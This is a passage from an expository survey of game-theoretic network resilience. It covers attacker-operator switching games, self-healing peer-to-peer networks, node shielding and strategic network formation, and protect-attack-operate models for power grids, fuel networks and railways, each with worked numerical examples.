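Bérczi-Kovács and Frank (2025), in *How to see the forest despite the trees*, outline a proof that also shows the operator how to play. When the attacker deletes a link from one of the two trees, that tree falls into two parts. The other tree still connects all the nodes, so it has a link that joins those parts, and the operator makes that link permanent. The two ends of a permanent link count as one node, like the ends of a secure link in the three-stage game. The network now has one fewer node and still contains two separate spanning trees, so the operator can answer the next deletion in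 the same way. If the attacker deletes a link that is in neither tree, the operator can make any reply. The operator finishes within n − 1 moves.

In the complete network on four nodes W, X, Y and Z, one tree consists of WX, XY and YZ and the other of WY, WZ and XZ. Suppose the attacker deletes XY. The first tree splits into WX and YZ, and the operator can rejoin the parts by making XZ permanent. If the attacker then deletes WY, node Y drops out of the second tree, so the operator reconnects it by making YZ, from the first tree, permanent. Node W still has two links, WX and WZ, and when the attacker deletes one, the operator keeps the other.

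If the network doesn't contain two spanning trees with no links in common, the attacker can win. By the theorem of Tutte and Nash-Williams, the nodes can then be divided into q groups with fewer than 2(q − 1) links between them. The attacker moves first and deletes only links between groups, so the operator secures at most q − 2 of them, and joining the groups takes q − 1. In the six-town network, each town can be its own group. The attacker deletes four of the eight roads and the operator secures the other four, but a spanning tree needs five.

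A ninth road from A to F isn't enough if the attacker starts, because the operator still gets only four roads, but the operator gets five if it starts. Bérczi-Kovács and Frank note that an operator that moves first needs only two spanning trees that share at most one link. The nine-road network contains such a pair, so whichever side moves first wins.

Two spanning trees that share no links need 2(n − 1) links in total, nearly twice the n links of a ring. For ten nodes, that is 18 links instead of 10. The ring loses the switching game on the attacker's second move, but the 18-link network stays connected even after the attacker deletes nine links, as long as the operator can reply to each cut. Three cuts made at once can disconnect it, because an 18-link network on ten nodes always has a node with three links or fewer.

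An operator with the 20-link Harary network needs no other design for this game. Bérczi-Kovács and Frank show that a network with edge connectivity 2k still contains k separate spanning trees after losing any k links. The operator would therefore still win if the attacker deleted two links before the game began.

Keeping only two particular nodes connected, as in Shannon's original game, can take fewer links. The operator needs a group of nodes that includes both of them and whose internal links include two spanning trees with no link in common, whatever the rest of the network looks like. A utility that has to keep one hospital connected to one power station could concentrate its links around that pair. The six-town network has no such group for any pair of towns, so an attacker that moves first can separate any two it chooses.

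### Several deletions for each reply

The guarantee from two trees depends on the attacker deleting only one road before each reply. Suppose three towns lie in a row, with three parallel roads between each pair of neighbours. The network contains three separate spanning trees, more than the operator needs against one deletion at a time. But an attacker that deletes two roads per turn can first remove one from each bundle. The operator then secures a road in one bundle, and the attacker removes the two roads left in the other. Chvátal and Erdős credit John Adrian Bondy with observing that any number of separate trees can fail in this way if the row is long enough.

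Densely linked networks hold up much better. For a large complete network of n nodes, Chvátal and Erdős proved that the operator, securing one link per turn, wins if the attacker deletes fewer than about n/(4 log n) links per turn and loses if it deletes more than about n/log n. With 10,000 nodes, these limits are roughly 270 and 1,090. The attacker wins by gathering a group of nodes with no secured links, deleting the links among them, and then deleting their remaining links faster than the operator can secure one for each node.

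In *Multistage Positional Games* (2022), the two sides play in stages, and each stage uses only the links that the operator secured in the previous one. The operator can pair up its separate spanning trees and use the replacement strategy on each pair, which preserves one tree per pair. A complete network of 16 nodes contains eight separate trees, so the operator has four after the first stage, two after the second and one after the third. A network that must withstand repeated campaigns with no rebuilding in between therefore needs about twice as many trees for each additional campaign.

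### Networks that heal themselves

In the switching game, the operator can only keep links that already exist, but in peer-to-peer networks, where users' computers connect directly to one another, it can also easily create new ones. *The Forgiving Graph* (Hayes, Saia and Trehan, 2009) analyses such a network when the attacker deletes nodes instead of links. At each step, the attacker, who knows the whole network and the repair method, deletes one node or adds a new one. After a deletion, the lost node's neighbours learn of it, exchange messages and add links before the next attack.

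Keeping the network connected is easy, but a careless repair can overload some nodes or make routes very long. Suppose the attacker deletes a hub with 1,024 neighbours that have no other links. If one neighbour takes over as the hub, it has 1,023 links and becomes the next target. If the neighbours form a ring, each has only two links, but some are 512 steps apart. Links can also build up gradually. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* (Trehan, 2010) gives an example in which a node gains one link from the repair after each of three deletions. A long series of such repairs can leave a single node with links to much of the network.

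The Forgiving Graph replaces a deleted node with a balanced binary tree, which branches in two at each level. The deleted node's neighbours are the leaves, and the branching points are virtual nodes whose roles the neighbours take on. Each neighbour takes on at most one such role for every neighbour it has lost. If a hub with eight neighbours is deleted, the repair adds eight links among them. No neighbour gets more than three of these links, and the farthest pair is five steps apart instead of two. With 1,024 neighbours, the tree has ten levels of branching, so no two neighbours are more than 20 steps apart.

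The attacker may then delete one of those neighbours, which can break several repair trees at once. The algorithm cuts the damaged trees into complete ones, whose leaf counts are powers of two, and merges trees of equal size, much like adding binary numbers. For example, a tree with five leaves splits into pieces of 4 and 1, and a tree with three leaves splits into pieces of 2 and 1. The two single leaves make a 2, the two 2s make a 4, and the two 4s make one complete tree with eight leaves. The merged tree is as shallow as a binary tree with that many leaves can be, so routes don't keep getting longer with each repair.

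Hayes and colleagues compare the healed network with the one that would exist if the attacker had added the same nodes but deleted none. They state that a node that would have had d links has at most 3d in the healed network, and that two nodes that would have been ℓ steps apart are at most ℓ log₂ n steps apart, where n is the number of nodes that have ever been in the network.

The bound on links looks slightly too low. The proof counts the three links of a virtual node but leaves out the link from the neighbour's own place at the bottom of the tree. Including that link gives 4d. A neighbour can end up with four links if the deleted hub had at least nine neighbours.

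No method can avoid the increase in distance without overloading some nodes. Before the attack, each of the hub's 1,024 neighbours was two steps from every other. If each may have at most three links after the attack, a node can reach at most three others in the first step, six more in the second and twelve more in the third. After eight steps it has reached at most 765 others, so some node must be at least nine steps away.

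Trehan's thesis compares the Forgiving Graph with two earlier methods.

| Method | Most links for a node that would have had d | Growth in distances | Can nodes join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | d + 2 log₂ n | No limit proved | Yes |
| Forgiving Tree | d + 3 | The longest distance grows by at most a factor of about the logarithm of the highest degree | No |
| Forgiving Graph | 3d as published | Every distance grows by at most a factor of log₂ n | Yes |

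DASH also arranges the neighbours in a binary tree, but it puts those that have gained the most links so far at the bottom, where they gain no more. Only the neighbours of the deleted node take part. Trehan proves that if a method has this restriction and also limits how many links a node gains in each repair, an attacker can force it to give some node at least log₂ n extra links. Trehan (2019) lists later algorithms, including Xheal, which is also designed to keep the network hard to split into large pieces.

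*Robust Routing Made Easy* (2023) points out that longer routes mean longer delays. Nodes must also update their routing information after each loss, which reinforcing the network in advance avoids. Repair mechanisms can also fail. Skype's network crashed for about 48 hours in August 2007, disrupting service to some 200 million users, and the company attributed the crash to its self-healing mechanisms.

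All three methods assume that any two nodes can connect when needed. This is reasonable for computers on the Internet, but a utility can't build a transmission line between any two substations before the next attack. Hayes and colleagues leave open how to heal networks whose new links can span only short distances, such as sensor networks.

The number of new links may be limited too. In *Effective Self-Healing Networks against Attacks or Disasters in Resource Allocation Control* (2020), the network can reuse only a fraction of the deleted nodes' links. Some of the reused links form rings around the damaged areas to keep the surroundings connected, and others create additional loops. *More Tolerant Reconstructed Networks by Self-Healing against Attacks in Saving Resource* (2021) describes an improved version of the method, which could make the healed network more robust and efficient than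 the original when at least half of the lost links were reusable. Some results appeared to depend on the shape of the network, and a power grid with long routes was one special case.

### Simulating rounds of attack and recovery

The self-healing theorems hold against any sequence of deletions. Simulations can test only particular attacks, but they can include recruitment of new nodes and compare the damage under different rules. In *The topology of covert conflict*, Nagaraja and Anderson simulated attacks on a scale-free network of 400 nodes. Their examples of such attacks included police action against covert groups and the closure of file-sharing networks. In each round, the attacker removed ten nodes, ten new ones joined, and the nodes could then rewire their links. The attacker could see the whole network, but each node had information only about the part it was connected to. If the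 network split, the parts had no way to reconnect.

Replacing the lost nodes did little by itself. When the attacker always removed the nodes with the most links, the network broke up after two rounds if no new nodes replaced them. It lasted three rounds if the new nodes linked to others at random and four if they preferred well-connected nodes, as in the original network.

Nagaraja and Anderson then let a node with many links split its role among a group of nodes, which shared its outside links. Groups arranged in rings delayed the collapse to about the twelfth round but left the network even more fragmented than random replacement did. Cliques, groups in which every node linked to every other, kept nearly the whole network connected throughout the 30 or so rounds.

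The attacker did better against cliques by removing the nodes with the highest betweenness, those that lie on the largest number of shortest routes. The network held together for about 14 rounds, then split, and its largest component stayed at about 200 nodes. Larger cliques kept more nodes connected. The largest component settled at about 150 nodes with cliques of eight and almost 300 with cliques of twenty.

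The best defence in the study combined cliques with delegation, in which a busy node passes one of its contacts to another neighbour. Delegation alone only postponed the collapse to about round 14. But a network that delegated for some time before the attacks began, and then formed cliques, split later and kept a larger component than one that used cliques alone.

Much of this success may come from the simulation placing no limit on new links. A clique of twenty nodes has 190 internal links, compared with 20 in a ring of the same size. Kim and Anderson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness of Networks*, later repeated the exercise with a limited number of new links and no rewiring. They used twelve artificial networks with about 600 nodes each and three real ones, based on a company's email, political blogs and US air routes.

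In each of 100 rounds, the attacker removed ten nodes and the operator added ten. The attacker chose its targets at random, by number of links, or by betweenness. Each new node received the network's original average number of links multiplied by a weight w. The operator attached these links to random nodes, to nodes that already had many links, or mostly to nodes with low betweenness, a rule called balanced replenishment. The operator didn't know which nodes had disappeared, since otherwise it could have restored them.

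Balanced replenishment was usually best. In a sparse random network with an average of 3.2 links per node and w = 1, it kept the largest component at full size for all 100 rounds against both targeted attacks. With the other two rules, the largest component shrank by half within 40 rounds.

Networks that started with more links were much easier to maintain. In nine of the fifteen networks, which averaged about six or more links per node, balanced replenishment prevented serious damage at w = 0.5, so new nodes needed only half the usual number of links. Four sparser networks needed a weight between 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining two suffered some damage even under the best rule. Random replenishment was enough for most of the dense networks at w = 1, but did not fully protect the blog and airport networks against the betweenness attack even at w = 1.5.

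Balanced replenishment did badly in one network, which, like the Internet, had clusters joined by a few gateway nodes. The attacker's first ten removals broke the clusters apart. The new nodes connected to unimportant nodes in different clusters, so they became the new gateways and the attacker's next targets. Random replenishment worked better there, unless the operator could add more nodes per round than the attacker removed.

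In every network, the largest component shrank badly once the average number of links per node fell below 2. A spanning tree averages just under 2, so a network below 2 has almost no spare links and usually can't connect all its nodes. Staying above 2 didn't guarantee safety, as the gateway network showed.

Kim and Anderson also varied the number of new nodes from seven to thirteen per round while the attacker kept removing ten. The largest component after 50 rounds was bigger when the operator added more nodes, and this effect was clearest in the sparse networks. With seven new nodes per round, a network of 600 nodes shrinks by a quarter over 50 rounds, however well the operator places the new links.

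## Shielding nodes, and networks that nobody designs as a whole

In the games so far, the operator has mostly relied on spare links and repairs. It can also shield some of its nodes, making them immune to attack, for example by fortifying a substation.

### One shield or many spare links

Dziubiński and Goyal (2012), in *Network Design and Defence*, work out when shields are worth buying. The operator builds a network on n nodes and pays c_L for each link and c_S for each shield. The attacker sees the network and its shields, then removes up to k unshielded nodes along with their links. The operator's payoff is 1 minus its costs if the surviving nodes can all reach one another, and minus its costs otherwise.

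Without shields, the operator needs a Harary network that survives k removals. With one shield, it can build a star and put the shield on the hub, the node linked to all the others. No attack can then separate the survivors. No other network with a shield is as cheap, because every other tree has at least two nodes whose removal would split it, and each of these needs a shield. The star therefore beats the Harary network if

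c_S < c_L × ([(k − 1)n / 2, rounded up] + 1).

The right-hand side is the cost of the links that the shield replaces. Suppose there are ten nodes, a link costs 0.02 and a shield costs 0.05. The star then costs 9 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.23, whatever the attacker can do.

| Nodes the attacker can remove | Links needed without a shield | Payoff without a shield | Payoff with a shielded star | Links the shield replaces |
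|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 11 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 16 |

Against a single removal, the ring is slightly cheaper than the shielded star because the shield costs as much as two and a half links and saves only one. To withstand each further removal, an operator without shields has to build five more links, while the star needs no more.

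In the link-cutting game of Bravard and colleagues, the operator had to protect all nine links of a tree to make ten nodes safe. One shield is enough here only because the attacker can't cut links. If it could, each cut would separate one node from the star.

The star also depends entirely on its one shield. If an attack on a shielded node succeeds with probability π, the star stays connected with probability 1 − π. The operator could instead shield two hubs and link both to each of the other eight nodes. This network needs 16 links and fails only if both shields fail, so it stays connected with probability 1 − π². At the prices above, with π = 0.3 and an attacker that can remove five nodes, the operator earns 0.47 from the star, 0.49 from the two-hub network and 0.40 from a 30-link network without shields. Dziubiński and Goyal illustrate the two-hub design with six nodes and two removals,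 but in that case either a ring of shielded nodes or an unshielded network of nine links always does at least as well.

### Counting the nodes that are lost

The all-or-nothing payoff does not count the outer nodes that a star loses. Dziubiński and Goyal also consider a network whose value is the sum of the values of its components, where a component's value grows faster than its size. A common choice is the square of the number of nodes, so ten connected nodes are worth 100, while two separate groups of five are worth 50 in total.

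If the attacker can remove two nodes, the shielded star keeps a value of 8² = 64. Shielding seven of the nine outer nodes as well would gain nothing, because the attacker would remove the other two. The eighth outer shield adds 17 and the ninth adds 19. The operator should therefore shield all nine outer nodes if a shield costs less than 36/9 = 4, and none otherwise. Dziubiński and Goyal prove that when shields are perfect, the best number of shields is always zero, one or n.

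When the operator buys no shields, leaving some nodes exposed can be worthwhile if partial service has value. In one example, 28 nodes face an attacker that can remove two. A Harary network needs 42 links. The operator can instead connect 14 nodes in a core that stays connected after any two removals and link each of the other 14 to its own core node, for a total of 35 links. The attacker can then cut off two outer nodes by removing their core nodes. If the value is scaled so that 26 connected survivors are worth 1, this design is worth 0.855 after the attack. It is better than both the Harary network and no network when a link costs between about 0.021 and 0.023.

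### Shielding a network that already exists

Most operators inherit a network, and Dziubiński and Goyal (2014), in *How to Defend a Network*, study which of its nodes to shield when each attack has a cost. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network. If the cost of attacks is high, the attacker either removes a separator or does nothing, so the operator needs to shield at least one node in every separator worth attacking.

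The six-town network has four separators of two towns: B and C, D and E, B and E, and C and D. Shielding B and D, the two ends of one crossing, protects at least one town in each. Every other town has a road to B or D, so the surviving towns stay connected whatever the attacker removes. Shielding C and E works equally well, but none of the other 13 pairs does. Shielding B and C, for instance, lets the attacker cut off F by removing D and E.

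If attacks are cheap, the attacker also removes nodes that don't split the network, and the best defence can switch back and forth as the cost of an attack rises. Take a star of four nodes, where each connected group is worth the square of its number of nodes and each shield costs 3.5. The operator shields all four nodes if an attack costs less than 1. It shields none if an attack costs between 1 and 5, because a shielded hub would lose too many of its neighbours to justify the shield. Between 5 and 13 it shields only the hub, and above 13 it needs no shields because the attacker doesn't attack.

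### Attacks that spread and nodes that can't be trusted

A computer virus can spread from the first node it infects. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, defence and contagion in networks*, find that a star with all its protection at the hub is still best in a wide range of circumstances. The hub now also acts as a firewall between the outer nodes. Without shields, extra links only help the attacker, and the operator does better by splitting the network into separate pieces.

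Suppose the attacker infects one of ten nodes, the infection spreads to every unshielded node it can reach, and links are free. A network with every node shielded keeps a value of 100, a star with only its hub shielded keeps 81, and two separate unshielded groups of five keep 25. If each shield costs c, the operator should shield every node when c is below 19/9 (about 2.1), shield only the hub when c is between 19/9 and 56, and split the network into the two groups when c is above 56.

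All of this assumes the hub is on the operator's side. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) adds nodes that secretly work with the attacker and only pretend to use their shields. The operator knows how many there are but not which ones, and plans for the worst case. A star with a shielded hub is then useless, because the hub may be malicious.

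When there is one traitor and the attacker infects one node, the best shielded design is usually a generalised star. It has a core of k shielded nodes, all linked to each other. The operator links each outer node to exactly one core node, spreading the outer nodes as evenly as possible across the core. If the traitor is in the core, the network loses that node and the outer nodes linked to it, leaving n − n/k nodes, with n/k rounded up. If exactly one core node would have an extra outer node, the operator does better to leave that extra node unconnected.

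With ten nodes and the square as the value, their formulas give three designs:

| Price of a shield | Best design | Value kept in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.4 | All ten nodes shielded and linked to each other | 81 |
| 3.4 to 7.8 | Five shielded core nodes, each with one outer node | 64 |
| Above 7.8 | Two separate groups of five, no shields | 25 |

With one possible traitor, shields are therefore worth buying only up to a price of 7.8, rather than 56. In larger networks, they are worth buying at higher prices. With 50 nodes, the best core shrinks from 50 nodes to 25, 17, 13, 10 and then 5 as the price rises, and the operator buys no shields above 195. Janus and colleagues expect similar designs for several traitors but have not proved this.

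Links are free in this model, so joining every pair of the five core nodes, which takes ten links, adds no cost. If links cost money, a ring of five links would be enough to keep the core connected after losing any one node.

### When each node buys its own shield

In many networks, separate owners decide how well to protect their own parts. Cerdeiro, Dziubiński and Goyal, in *Individual Security, Contagion, and Network Design*, let an operator choose the links but leave each node to pay for its own shield. The surviving nodes in a component share its value equally, so if a component of n nodes is worth n², each node receives n.

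In a star of ten nodes where each shield costs 20, shielding the hub would save a value of 81. The hub would receive only 9 of that, so it doesn't buy a shield. The operator's best option is then to build two separate groups of five, which keep a value of 25, compared with 81 − 20 = 61 for the star with a shielded hub.

Nodes can also buy too much protection. Suppose a shield costs 5. In one equilibrium, only the hub buys a shield, and the total is 81 − 5 = 76. In another, all ten nodes buy one because the attacker would target any node without a shield, and the total is only 100 − 50 = 50.

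This second problem arises because the attacker chooses its target. de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) find that agents who share sensitive information always invest too little in security when attacks are random, but not necessarily when the attacker targets the least protected of them. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, also find that a strategic attacker gives each agent an extra reason to overinvest, because an agent that protects itself diverts the attack to somebody else.

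Cerdeiro and colleagues show that the operator can correct some of these problems by choosing the right links. Suppose there are 17 nodes and a shield costs 11. In a star of all 17, every node may end up buying a shield, which leaves a total of 289 − 187 = 102 after shield costs. The operator can instead build a star of 12 nodes and a separate group of 5. The hub buys a shield because its component is worth 12 to it, but nobody in the group of 5 buys one because that component is worth only 5 to each member. The attacker destroys the group of 5, and the total is 144 − 11 = 133.

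Nodes can also end up with too little protection because they fail to coordinate. In a fully linked network of six nodes with shields priced between 1 and 2, everyone buying a shield is an equilibrium, but so is nobody buying one, because a lone shielded node would survive with no neighbours. The operator can rule out the equilibrium without shields by linking one hub to a group of three and a group of two, with links among the members of each group. The hub gains from a shield even if nobody else has one, since the attacker would destroy the group of three and leave the hub with two neighbours. Once the hub has a shield, members of the group of three have a reason to buy them, and then so does everyone else.

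If the price is fixed and the value is the square, the share of the total lost by letting nodes choose their own shields shrinks towards zero as n grows. Janus and colleagues prove the same even when some nodes are traitors.

### When nodes also buy their own links

Nobody designs the Internet as a whole. *Strategic Network Formation with Attack and Immunization* (Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2016) models a network in which each node decides which links to buy, at C_E each, and whether to buy immunity for C_I. The attacker sees the network and infects one node without immunity, called a vulnerable node. The infection destroys that node's vulnerable region, which is the node itself and every vulnerable node it can reach without passing through an immune one. A surviving node earns the size of its remaining component, and every node pays for what it bought.

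There are three types of attacker:

- The maximum carnage attacker infects the largest vulnerable region, choosing at random if there is a tie.
- The random attacker infects a vulnerable node at random, so larger regions are more likely targets.
- The maximum disruption attacker chooses the region whose loss leaves the lowest total payoff, which often means splitting the network.

In one of their examples, two of the three regions are each twice as large as the other one. The carnage attacker attacks each large region with probability 0.5. The random attacker attacks the two large regions with probability 0.4 each and the small one with probability 0.2. The disruption attacker always attacks the small region, because losing it splits the network.

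Without attacks, the only equilibrium networks are trees and the empty network. With attacks, Goyal and colleagues also find rings, flowers made of several rings that meet at one node, networks in which two hubs each link to all the other nodes, and forests of separate trees. An equilibrium network with n ≥ 4 nodes has at most 2n − 4 links, which for ten nodes is 16, compared with 9 in a tree. The number is limited because an attack destroys only one region. If a link cuts across a ring of immune nodes and separate regions, the rest of the ring still connects the survivors after any attack, so the link's owner can save money by dropping it. An experiment with over 100 people produced a network close to equilibrium.

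With ten nodes, C_E = 2 and C_I = 3, one equilibrium is a star with an immune hub in which each outer node buys its own link. An outer node survives with probability 8/9 and is then in a component of nine, so its expected payoff is 8 − 2 = 6. Immunity would raise the 8 to 9 but cost 3. The hub earns 9 − 3 = 6, and without immunity it would lose everything. The nodes earn 60 in total. With 1,000 nodes, the same star earns 996,000 out of a conceivable 1,000,000.

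Goyal and colleagues proved that other equilibria can't be much worse if they have at least one link and one immune node, and prices stay fixed above 1 as the network grows. Against the carnage and random attackers, total welfare is at least n² minus some constant times n^(5/3). Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, 2025) improved this bound to n² minus a constant times n, and proved it for the disruption attacker too. With 1,000 nodes, n^(5/3) is 100,000, which is 100 times n.

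For the carnage and random attackers, the proof considers vulnerable nodes whose loss would split the network. At equilibrium, a path between two immune nodes contains at most 2C_E + 1 of them, because otherwise one of the two would buy a direct link to the other. The proof then picks one immune node and sorts the vulnerable splitting nodes into a limited number of layers. Any other node depends on at most one node in each layer to reach the immune one, so the possible losses in a layer add up to at most n nodes. The chance that the attack hits any particular node in a layer is at most a constant divided by n, because a node at greater risk would buy immunity. Each layer therefore adds only a constant to the expected loss, and the immune node expects to reach all but a fixed number of the others. Squaring the number of nodes it expects to reach and subtracting the cost of at most 2n − 4 links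 and n immunities gives the bound.

The disruption attacker is harder to analyse because one new link can change its target. In a 25-node example, it would destroy a single node and leave pieces of 7, 2, 8 and 7 nodes. If an immune node in the 2-node piece buys a link to a vulnerable region of seven nodes, the attacker does more harm by destroying that region instead. The buyer's component after the attack then grows from 2 nodes to 11, so the buyer would pay up to 9 for a link to a node that is certain to be destroyed. Doubez and colleagues show that such cases occur only in small networks. In networks of more than (C_E + C_I + 2)(2C_I + 3C_E) nodes, which is 84 when C_E = 2 and C_I = 3, every equilibrium with a link and an immune node is connected, and the attack destroys at most one node and leaves the rest connected.

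### Why other models find worse outcomes

In Blume, Easley and colleagues' *Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, self-interested nodes lose most of the available value. Each node earns a fixed amount a for every direct link. Nodes fail at random, a failure crosses each link with probability p, and nodes cannot buy immunity. The best networks give each node slightly more than 1/p links (about ten when p = 0.1), for a payoff of about a/p. Beyond about 1/p links per node, failures start to spread through much of the network. Two nodes that add a link get the whole benefit, while many others share the extra risk, so nodes add too many links. In a stable network, the worst-off node earns only a small fraction of a/p.

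Goyal and colleagues' game removes most of this temptation. Nodes gain from every node they can reach, so a well-connected node gains little from another link, and immune nodes stop the infection. The value of staying connected also grows with the network, while the price of immunity stays the same. The hub that would not pay 20 for immunity in a star of ten would pay it in a star of 22, where it would receive 21. The bound is therefore reassuring for a large peer-to-peer network, but much less so for a dozen utilities with expensive equipment.

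It also leaves out some bad equilibria, such as the empty network, which is an equilibrium if a link costs more than 1. There, ten isolated nodes earn only 9 in total. *Network Formation under Random Attack and Probabilistic Spread* (2019) lets the infection cross each link only with some probability. In some equilibria, total earnings are then only a fixed fraction of n², however large the network.

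The harm also depends on the attacker's aims. Doubez and colleagues construct an attacker that does more harm than one that tries to minimise the total payoff. In their equilibrium, links and immunity cost 6 each, nine nodes form a connected group, and the rest stay isolated. The total payoff for n nodes is n + 17, or 1,017 for 1,000 nodes. An isolated node that could join the group safely would earn 10 − 6 = 4 instead of about 1. The equilibrium holds only because joining would redirect the attack.

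### Games that only count components

Some models ignore the network's layout. In Rao, Ma and colleagues' *On Resilience of Cyber-Physical Infrastructures Using Discrete Product-Form Games*, the operator decides how many computer components and how many physical components to reinforce, and the attacker decides how many components of one kind to attack. Each side minimises the money it expects to waste. If P is the probability that the infrastructure survives, this is (1 − P) times total spending for the operator, including the original cost of the system, and P times its own spending for the attacker. At equilibrium, the operator reinforces components until another one would reduce the failure probability by the same percentage as it raises total spending.

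This approach suits systems with thousands of components, for which a full map may be unavailable or too large to analyse. It represents the layout only by a function that gives the probability of a computer failure when the physical part has failed. In one example, a single fibre connects the four switches at each site, and Rao and colleagues set this function to four times the physical failure probability. This gives an impossible value above 1 when physical failure is more than 25 percent likely, which probably explains why a system with many sites appears almost certain to survive in their example with half the components reinforced.

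Even a better function doesn't show where the operator should put its shields. In the six-town network, a counting game gives all 15 ways of shielding two towns the same score, though only two of the 15 keep the survivors connected against every attack. In a star of ten nodes, one shield can save the network if it is on the hub, but anywhere else it leaves the hub exposed.

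## Power grids and roads: attacks on networks that carry flow

Most of the games so far score a network by which nodes can still reach one another. That score is too coarse for a power grid or a road network, where service also depends on how much the surviving links can carry. Suppose three lines connect a power station to a town that needs 10 units of power. Line A can carry 6 units, and lines B and C can carry 4 each. If the attacker cuts A and B, the town gets only 4 units and is 6 short. If the attacker cuts B and C, the town gets 6 units and is 4 short. Edge connectivity is the same after either attack, because one line still connects the town to the station.

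On roads, the loss is usually time. Suppose 100 drivers share two equal roads, and a trip takes 20 minutes plus a fifth of a minute for each car on the same road. With 50 cars on each road, every trip takes 30 minutes. If one road closes, everyone can still get to work, but every trip takes 40 minutes.

### How power divides between lines

A pipeline operator can choose how much to send through each pipe. A grid operator mainly chooses how much each power station produces, and physics determines how the power divides between the lines. Most attack models use a simplified version of this physics, in which

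flow on a line = B(θ₁ − θ₂).

B is the line's susceptance, which measures how easily power flows along it. θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends, which measure how far the alternating voltage at each end is ahead of the voltage elsewhere. Parallel lines share both ends, so if their susceptances are equal they carry equal flows, even when one could carry more.

If A, B and C have equal susceptances, they can deliver only 12 units together instead of 14, because B and C are full when each line carries 4. If the attacker cuts B, A and C can deliver only 8, which leaves the town 2 units short even though the capacities of A and C add up to 10. Adding a weak line can also reduce the total delivered. If a line with a capacity of 1 and the same susceptance ran beside A alone, the pair could deliver only 2 units, and the operator would do better to switch the weak line off.

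For reasons like these, Alderson and colleagues caution against judging a grid by its layout alone. They recommend using the models operators already use to run their systems, which include capacities, demand and physics.

### Protect, attack, operate

Gerald Brown, Matthew Carlyle, Javier Salmerón, Kevin Wood and David Alderson developed a family of models that start from the operator's own decisions. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, advise building such a model from the inside out. Let y be an operating plan, x an attack and w a protection plan, and let f(w, x, y) be the resulting cost, including a penalty for unserved demand. The three models are

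- operate: min over y of f(w, x, y)
- attack and operate: max over x of [min over y of f(w, x, y)]
- protect, attack and operate: min over w of {max over x of [min over y of f(w, x, y)]}

In the last model, the operator protects parts of the network, the attacker sees this and strikes, and the operator runs what is left as well as it can.

The operating plan can include repairs. Suppose the operator of the three lines can shield one of them, and the attacker then cuts two. One crew repairs one line at a time, taking three days for A and one day each for B and C. The damage is the total unserved demand in unit-days, where one unit-day is one unit unserved for one day. For simplicity, the operator can load each line up to its capacity.

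If the attacker cuts A and B, the crew should repair B first. The town is then 6 units short for one day and 2 short for the three days it takes to repair A, a total of 12 unit-days. Repairing A first would leave the town 6 short for three days, a total of 18. If the attacker cuts B and C, the town is 4 short for one day, and one repair restores full service. An attack on a shielded line has no effect.

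| Attack | No shield | Shield on A | Shield on B | Shield on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| A and C | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 12 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Shielding A reduces the worst loss from 12 to 4, but shielding either of the other lines doesn't reduce it. A second repair crew would reduce the loss only to 10, because A would still take three days to repair. A fourth line with a capacity of 4 would reduce the loss to 2, so it would be better than the shield if the two cost the same.

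With equal susceptances, shielding A is still the best choice, but the loss is 6 instead of 4. After the first repair, A and one 4-unit line can deliver only 8 units, so the town is 2 units short for another day.

### Why no list of the most important links exists

Alderson and colleagues' invented fuel network, which costs 25 dollars to run undamaged, shows the value of protection in a larger system. This table gives the cost after the worst attack for each number of breaks, when the operator has protected the best set of links against that many breaks.

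| Links broken | None protected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 29 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 62 | 50 | 47 | 47 | 42 | 40 |
| 3 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 64 | 49 | 43 |
| 4 | 113 | 82 | 74 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 5 | 131 | 104 | 96 | 80 | 65 | 59 |

Protecting an additional link can save more than protecting an earlier one. When the attacker can break three links, the first protected link saves 7 dollars, the second another 13 and the fourth another 15. If several attacks are almost equally harmful, blocking one saves little because the attacker switches to the next most harmful.

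The best links to protect also change with the number of breaks, so the operator can't rank links once and work down the list. The choice between building and protecting links can change too. When building a new link costs twice as much as protecting an old one and the budget is enough to protect four links, the operator should build two new links if it expects two breaks, build one and protect two if it expects three, and protect four if it expects five.

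An operator rarely knows how many breaks to expect, so Alderson and colleagues suggest comparing the resilience curves of the possible plans. When they compared three plans with a budget of two units, building one particular link was best for every number of breaks except two, where it was a close second.

Alderson, Brown and Carlyle apply the same method to a map of the Soviet railways from about 1955, which could carry 163,000 tons a day from one end to the other. Four well-chosen cuts reduce this to about 50,000 tons, and seven reduce it to zero. With six sections protected, just over 80,000 tons get through after four cuts, and about a fifth of the original capacity remains after ten. They also tried 10,000 random attacks for each number of cuts. As the number of cuts rose, even the most harmful of these did far less damage than the worst possible attack, so an operator that tests its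 network by random sampling will probably overestimate its safety.

### Solving the problem with a growing list

Small cases need no special method. If the operator can protect three of seven bridges and the attacker can strike two, there are 735 combinations, and a computer can check them all. For larger networks, Alderson and colleagues use decomposition, which keeps a short list of attacks and lengthens it only when necessary:

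1. Put any one attack on the list.
2. Find the protection plan that does best against the attacks on the list. Its cost is a lower bound on the answer, because the attacker may have something worse.
3. Find the worst attack against that plan. Its cost is an upper bound, because the operator can guarantee it by choosing the plan.
4. If the bounds meet, stop. Otherwise, add the new attack to the list and return to step 2.

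In the three-line example, suppose the list starts with the attack on B and C. Shielding B reduces the loss from this attack to zero, so the lower bound is 0. The worst attack against that plan hits A and C and causes a loss of 12. The upper bound is therefore 12, and this attack is added to the list. Against the two listed attacks, shielding A limits the loss to 4, shielding B to 12 and shielding C to 6. The operator switches to shielding A, and the lower bound rises to 4. The worst attack against the new plan also causes a loss of 4, so the bounds meet without the attack on A and B ever being listed.

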